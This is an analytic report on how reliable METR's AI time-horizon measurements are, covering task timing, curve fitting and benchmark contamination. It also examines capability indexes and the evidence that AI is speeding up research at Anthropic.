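In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different evaluation software, which made little difference to the results.

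The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not themselves changed:

| Model | TH1 horizon in minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

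TH1.1 lowered the estimated time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days under TH1 to 131 days under TH1.1 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR reused the oldest models' TH1 values instead of retesting them.

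The trend's starting date affects the estimated doubling time even more than the choice of tasks does. The same January 2026 release gives doubling times of 196 days and 89 days, depending on the starting date. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the starting date.

METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting. The program penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. METR removed the penalty in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The TH1.1 values above for the newest models are therefore somewhat too high.

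By 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. Under the formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would still pass a 30-hour task 37% of the time, and TH1.1 had no tasks that long. The data would therefore include almost no tasks where the curve predicts success less than half the time, and the estimate would depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

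*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's results on a new set of tasks, TH2. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the new set includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Citing The Information, Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models still did worse than people on tasks that need judgment.

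"About a work week", or 40 hours, is a second-hand round figure, too imprecise for fine comparisons. It lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6, a model from February. The doubling time is more informative. At 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is close to TH1's 109 days for models since 2024 and longer than TH1.1's 89 days. The November figure is therefore consistent with the rapid growth that began around 2024, and doesn't by itself show that growth has sped up again.

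### What the number does not mean

An 8-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours. People often take it to mean that the model can work on its own for eight hours, which is one of the misreadings METR has listed. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. Kimi K3's best attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun lasted 3.6 days, but that doesn't show how long a person would have taken to make the same improvements.

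GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes under TH1. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task near that length. Running GPT-5 again would help only on the tasks with mixed results. A user who knew which tasks it always passed could already hand them over, but the time horizon does not identify them.

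For some work, a model that succeeds half the time is close to useless. According to the METR note, tasks where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot may need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. On the example curve with an 8-hour horizon, the 98% point is only about five minutes. That figure is unreliable, because the existing tasks can't be used to measure performance at such high success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

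Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting images. At that ratio, a model with an 8-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes in visual computer work. Even within software, how long a task takes humans may not always predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of priced software jobs, and the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. OpenAI found no correlation between price and the model's success rate, and it isn't clear why.

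METR expects its task times to be longer than professionals would need in their everyday work, because its contractors are skilled but new to each project. Suppose a repair takes a contractor eight hours and an engineer who knows the code two. A model with an 8-hour horizon has an even chance of making the repair, but success would save the company only two hours of its engineer's time. The difference matters particularly for automating AI research, because researchers at an AI company know their own code, past experiments and colleagues' plans.

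Doubling the horizon does not double the work that AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate a research speed-up from a horizon, one would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest themselves. Most jobs also include messy tasks, with unclear goals and other people involved, and METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on tasks with more of these features.

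Very long horizons are even harder to interpret. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, while all the tasks in TH1 were self-contained. A three-year horizon might mean that a model could replace someone on a three-year project if it got regular advice from a manager, or that it could do the whole project without any advice. According to the note, there was no right answer, because METR had no tasks with repeated exchanges between the model and a person.

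## How far a time-horizon figure can be trusted

METR calculates the 95% confidence interval for each time horizon as if the human times were exact and the shape of the curve were correct, so mistakes in either make the real uncertainty larger. The published intervals are already wide. Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a January note for METR (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, might just as well be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

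### How long the tasks take people

METR has no usable human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (about 66) and relies on an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley. In a March analysis for METR, Alexander Barry compared such estimates with the times of people who finished the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task that METR lists at 8 hours based on an estimate could easily take 2 hours or 32. Real timings are noisy too, with 80% of individual attempts within a factor of three.

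Errors in estimated task lengths largely cancel out in the middle of the scale, but not at the top. Very long tasks are rare, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a 10-hour task that someone overestimated than a 40-hour task that someone underestimated. Passing it therefore tends to make a model look more capable than it is. Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how far the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

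The human times could also all be wrong in the same direction. ErnestScribbler tested this in November 2026 by shifting them by the typical spread between people. This raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. At TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, that factor amounts to about five months of progress. The shift changed doubling times by less than 10%.

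Time-horizon figures may be too low or too high. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the recorded times are much too long, which would inflate the horizons. METR recruited its testers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and had about three successful timings per task for the original suite. It paid them $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so most testers could earn more by taking longer.

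Nobody has measured how much the hourly pay lengthened the times. Witkin's better evidence is an experiment METR ran on problems in its own code, where the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If that ratio held across the whole suite, which is far from certain, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for someone who knew the code.

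METR agrees about the direction of the error, and recommends thinking of a 2-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. That is reasonable to measure, as long as METR does it consistently. But Witkin is right that "how long it takes humans" is too broad a label for it.

### What the curve assumes

Under METR's curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. Real models sometimes do, and a handful of such failures is enough to flatten the whole best-fitting curve. The flatter curve drops to 50% success at a longer task length, which raises the time horizon.

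When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A small change to METR's own method, using the same slope for every model, best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting.

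The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argued that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Moss estimated the best models' 80% horizon at roughly 6 minutes, whereas METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes.

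METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects this variation because it is fitted to both easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss's model had also mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The statistician had built a similar model that treated estimated and measured times separately, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Competent analysts using much the same data have therefore reached estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

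### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The method also assumes that the two rises are equally hard to achieve. If a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time a task gets twice as long, they fall by 0.6 × log₂(10) ≈ 2.0 when it gets ten times as long, whatever its starting length. The model therefore has to improve by the same amount for either rise.

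Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption in October 2026 using METR's results for 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a set of statistical methods, common in educational testing, that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together from who solved what. Here the AI models are the test-takers and METR's tasks are the questions:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × d

In this formula, p is the chance of success, a is the AI model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and b is the same for every AI model. The difficulty depends on the human time t, with allowances for the task's family and for the task itself:

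d = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but never fall. All the AI models share one spline, so it is a general conversion from human time to difficulty for AI.

The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises across that stretch by a quarter as much as the straight line implies. A model would then need to gain 0.5 in log-odds to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and 2.0 to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two increases would look equal on METR's chart, although the first needed a quarter of the improvement.

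Nguyen and Fithian found that a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon had fairly similar chances of success on tasks of every length. The gains in horizon around the time of GPT-4 therefore exaggerate how much the models improved.

The new curves also predict better. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted their curves to four groups at a time and predicted the results for the fifth. Both versions of their curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction barely changes the horizons of current interest.

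Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch, but METR's review of 50 recorded attempts by its own testers, which Witkin cites, may help explain it. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in human time among these tasks may therefore have little to do with how hard the tasks are.

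Despite these problems, METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability on software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

It is less clear that human time is a sensible unit for much longer work. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that it would be meaningless to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. Human time does predict AI success well overall on METR's software tasks, but those tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the same relationship should hold for longer ones. If there is another stretch beyond 30 hours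 where difficulty barely rises with human time, horizons will shoot up while models improve only a little. If difficulty rises steeply there instead, horizons will seem to stall while models keep getting better.

### Too few long tasks

The small number of long tasks also makes the intervals wider. METR reports that when it raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, the top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its horizon. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval was 5.5 times its horizon, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before METR added the tasks.

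The interval is lopsided because it is calculated from random draws of tasks, and in some draws Opus 4.6 passes nearly all the long ones. The curve fitted to those draws falls to 50% only at a task length longer than any in the suite. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

An interval this wide can make a measurement almost useless to a forecaster. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. Opus 4.6's interval covers that entire range, so in February the model's true horizon could have been far below the year-end forecast or already well above it. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

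Running a model more times on each task would not narrow the interval much, because later runs usually give the same result as the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

METR therefore needs more long tasks, such as those that Kinniment and colleagues used for TH2. But someone has to work out how long these tasks take people, and timing a week-long task is far more expensive than timing a day-long one. As METR adds longer tasks, more of the scale is likely to depend on estimates that can be off by a factor of four.

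### Tasks that AI companies train for

When a model's horizon depends on only a few tasks, it also matters which tasks they are. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that the best models' horizons moved through the 1-to-4-hour range during 2025, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published a description of each one. Most of the tasks were machine-learning problems or "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to find hidden text.

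A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it on many problems similar to METR's tasks, without seeing the tasks themselves. It might do this without meaning to raise the figure, because AI companies want their models to be good at machine learning and cybersecurity anyway. A lack of such training can also shorten the horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between 1 and 2 hours long but none of those between 2 and 4 hours, which pulled its horizon down to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly capture-the-flag contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons.

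The post also argued that the exponential trend might be little more than a product of the curve. Using only each model's overall success rate and a fixed slope, shash42 could reproduce the trend without knowing which tasks the model had passed. One reader noted that Opus 4.5 scored only about 5 percentage points higher than GPT-5 on METR's tasks overall, yet had twice the time horizon.

This argument is weaker. A METR researcher replied that quite different curves also give exponential growth. The growth is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length and the models' scores have risen at a steady rate. Another reader got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. shash42 eventually largely accepted that the choice of curve did not matter, but still thought that the overlap between METR's topics and the companies' priorities did.

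Barry later tested how much the public tasks affect the horizon estimates. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing the RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of that drop. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one RE-Bench task, training a small language model to chat, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time.

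Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did unusually well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The improvement was therefore probably real, but a few tasks of one type still accounted for almost five hours of the model's 12-hour time horizon.

Witkin thinks memorisation is a bigger problem than Barry's comparison suggests. HCAST supplied most of the original suite, and of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Witkin counted families in the 2025 suite, while Barry counted tasks in the larger 2026 suite, which may explain much of the difference. Barry's comparison is more informative because it measured the effect on time horizons, although it would miss any private tasks that closely resemble public problems.

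Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, no other people or agents are involved, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. METR itself listed these differences from real work, and Kwa admits they are hard to avoid. AI companies can train on any kind of task that a program can grade, so METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' to keep its benchmark from overstating what the models can do.

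### The trend and the level

Kwa regards the slope of the long-run trend as METR's main result, and the exact horizon of any one model as much less important. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that METR got every older model right but overestimated its longest tasks so badly that Opus 4.6's true horizon is 6 hours instead of 12. This removes exactly one doubling from the record, which matters a lot or a little depending on how many there were:

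| Period | Doubling time if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours | Doubling time if it is at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (3 seconds) to Opus 4.6, about 7 years | 6.1 months | 6.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour) to Opus 4.6, about 1 year | 3.3 months | 4.6 months |

The long-run trend hardly changes, but the last year's growth looks considerably slower. So the claim that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 is much safer than the claim that growth has recently sped up. Kwa reports that Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, has a similar worry that if METR has consistently misjudged the long tasks, it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

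Witkin expects this kind of error. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors but save little time on the short ones, in which case the true growth is slower. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR's stronger testers tended to take on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and mean the true growth is faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

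The trend also depends on how one defines a horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also failed more often as tasks got longer. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is probably much less stable than METR's, because if the human and AI success curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way.

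METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, though from very different starting levels. Witkin replied in a comment on the AI news site Transformer that this is weak support, because many of the human completion times in those benchmarks are also guesses and AI companies also train hard for all of them. This is a fair objection to treating the other fields as independent evidence, but the shared faults would have to keep growing at a steady exponential rate for years to create the trend by themselves.

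The level of the horizon is much less certain. When Barry removed the public tasks and corrected for noise in the human times, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is less than half the published figure and at the bottom of METR's interval. Even this lower figure is based on the times of contractors who are new to the code.

Even a reliable record of past growth leaves future growth uncertain. Moss fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data, and all four matched it about equally well. The 50% horizon reaches a month of human work around September 2028 if growth is steadily exponential, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, and around November 2027 under one form of accelerating growth. It almost never gets there under the curve that levels off. Kwa replied that METR's data back to 2019 would favour steady or slightly accelerating growth, but when Moss added the older models,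 the four curves still fitted about equally well.

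## Capability indexes and the pace of progress

A time horizon is estimated from one suite of tasks, and a few of those tasks can change the estimate by hours. A capability index pools many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on any single test. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic, OpenAI and METR now have their own indexes. The main public evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic comes from the company's own index.

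### Many benchmarks, one number

Averaging the scores would not work, because few benchmarks cover both old and new models, and ten points on a hard test may mean more than ten on an easy one. The ECI uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks, except that each item is a whole benchmark. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

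C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is larger for benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with ability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Take two models with abilities of 1 and 2, and two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2, slope 2) |
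|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 2) | 88% | 50% |

Model B is one unit better than model A, so it scores 15 percentage points higher on the easy benchmark and 38 points higher on the hard one.

In practice an analyst has only the four scores and must work backwards. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so the analyst can set A's ability to 1 and B's to 2. The four scores then determine the two difficulties and the two slopes. Suppose a third model scores 88% on the hard benchmark. Its log-odds are ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2, and solving 2 = 2 × (C − 2) puts its ability at 3. The analyst can therefore compare it with A and B even though it was never tested on the easy benchmark, where it would be expected to score about 95%. With hundreds of models and noisy scores, no set of values fits exactly, so a program searches for the values that fit best.

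Epoch AI sets its scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These numbers are arbitrary (an earlier version of the scale put GPT-5 at 2.7), so it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The scores have sizeable margins of error. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, released seven weeks earlier, is at 161.7, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of fitting the index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

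### From the index back to the research

Benchmarks usually serve to predict whether AI can automate AI research, but an index can also provide evidence of whether it is already doing so. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, new models should improve faster and the index should rise more steeply.

Unlike the task suites, a capability index doesn't need benchmarks that resemble research, because a new model is the product of everything its developers did, including their choice of what to try. But the index can only show an acceleration that has already started, and faster progress from any other cause would look the same as progress from automated research.

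Progress on the ECI has already accelerated once in this way. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the change was real. It fitted eight growth curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to the earlier data for four measures and tested how well each curve predicted the later data. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then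 a trend about two to three times as steep as that of the others.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that Epoch AI suggests companies have not trained for. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

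Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain any of the index's faster rise. A new training method made the index steeper by about the same factor that people now attribute to AI assistance. A steeper index is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research until someone has accounted for the other possible causes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, tried to do that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design in more detail. The METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and had internal data on AI use and on the models. METR took no payment except free use of Claude, which it needed mostly for data analysis.

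The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It includes models that Anthropic had not released. METR compared growth in AECI since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI growth, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI growth, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
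| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

If Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, it made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, whereas at 1.1 times it made about 13 months' worth, a speedup few people would have noticed.

METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used in training) was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some staff put the speed-up as high as 12 times. METR gave the polls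 little weight because people had answered without much thought.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the true speedup is 1.4 times and AI's share is the same, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast. As in Kwa's calculation, researchers' output would have to grow by more than either figure. Either speedup would count as AI research acceleration without implying AI research automation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers did report "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

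Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders are left largely with the AECI chart and METR's word that the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion.

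METR's assessment deserves some weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. However, one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic. The member declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

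### One big model, or a faster trend

An unusually large model can make the trend in a capability index look faster. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new, larger model adds 6 points at once while the underlying rate stays the same. Over the first year the index rises by 21 points, which looks 1.4 times as fast. Over two years it rises by 36 points instead of 30, which looks only 1.2 times as fast. If research had become faster, the ratio would stay at 1.4 over both periods.

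The candidate at Anthropic is Mythos, a model family larger than the company's Opus models. Epoch AI's public scores show how much a single release can change the estimated speed-up. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. By late May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had raised it to 157.7, a gain of about 16 points a year since September and 1.3 times the earlier rate. Twelve days later, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which raises the estimate to 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. These estimates use only the first and last scores in each period, so they are cruder than METR's fitted trends, but those trends also rest on few models.

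Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress has not changed. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's chart rule that out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump and a faster trend could still have occurred together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with several other sets of lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give Anthropic's researchers time to benefit from using the model, it becomes 1.69 times the earlier one.

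dprkay also tried leaving Mythos out. The remaining models, mostly from the Opus family, then improved by about 35 points a year, even faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. This is awkward for anyone who thinks Mythos explains everything. But Anthropic could have trained the newer Opus models on Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation, in which case part of their rise would be a smaller model catching up with a larger one. The Opus line can't stay steeper for long without crossing the Mythos line.

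METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter. As dprkay points out, Mythos could have been on the long-run compute trend while the Opus models released around the same time fell below it. There would then be a jump between the families even if compute overall wasn't growing faster. dprkay guesses that progress is about twice as fast now but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough to fit either that pattern or a single straight line.

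Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. A third researcher's preferred explanation is redacted in METR's report, which identifies it only as a factor other than AI.

### A late start on reasoning

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to the assessment with a different explanation. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the ECI's acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their trend became about twice as steep in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement doubled once, about a year apart, but the rate for the best score across the industry did not double twice. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

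This is a serious alternative because it accounts for both the size and shape of the change. It also fits Epoch AI's finding that the best models since September 2024 follow a single straight line. But it requires a delay, since Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a reasoning mode, in February 2025. It is compatible with METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. On that view, AI assistance would explain why the faster pace continued.

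OpenAI's progress can help test these two explanations. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should have sped up again in 2025–26, because its researchers have coding agents too. If late reasoning training is the cause, OpenAI should have stayed on its trend line from 2024.

Epoch AI's public scores are too sparse to decide between these. Splitting OpenAI's record at GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a speed-up of 1.1 times by April 2026, while splitting it at GPT-5 Pro two months later gives 1.6. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, includes the company's own ECI series, which is a better place to look for a second break. OpenAI treats the series as one of three research outputs, along with lines of code changed and experiments, and separately tracks inputs such as agent use. One could therefore check whether the index rises after agent use does, but would still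 have to account for hiring and compute.

### Tuning to the tests

A company can also raise its index by training models for the kinds of tests that go into it. Doing this to the same degree throughout would raise the trend line without making it steeper, so it creates a false acceleration only if the company has done more of it over time. EconoTimes reports that METR listed overfitting to benchmarks as one reason its estimate might be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow.

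One of these problems may explain why the figure dropped from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and the 1.4 should get less weight. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters more than the choice between most of the fitted lines.

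Saturation makes tuning harder to detect. METR says Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. On the easy benchmark in the example above, a model that improves from ability 3 to ability 4 raises its score from 95% to 98%. A handful of faulty or memorised questions could produce or hide a gain of that size.

A company has less control over what counts towards an index when an outside evaluator produces it. METR now has such an index, called MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues explain its modelling in an appendix to their November results. But their evaluations cover public models, and at Anthropic the unreleased models made an important difference. Kinniment and colleagues also report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Pooling benchmarks can't solve that problem if they are all running out of hard tasks.

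### Whether every point is worth the same

All of these comparisons assume that a point gained in 2026 represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2024. Lewis argues that this assumption is unjustified. Saying that something is rising twice as fast requires a scale with equal units, like a thermometer's, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not necessarily by how much.

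In the ECI, the logistic function sets the size of the units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score increase from 12% to 27%, from 27% to 50%, or from 73% to 88% counts as one unit of ability. Nothing in the scores shows that these gains are equal. Other curves can fit the data about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others.

Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve changes the broad picture much, since the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. The larger difficulty is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could still climb at a steady rate. The ECI estimates a slope for every benchmark, so it can be used to distinguish this from real steady progress, but only if all benchmarks follow a curve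 of the same shape. Without that assumption, the ECI can still rank the models but can't show how far apart they are.

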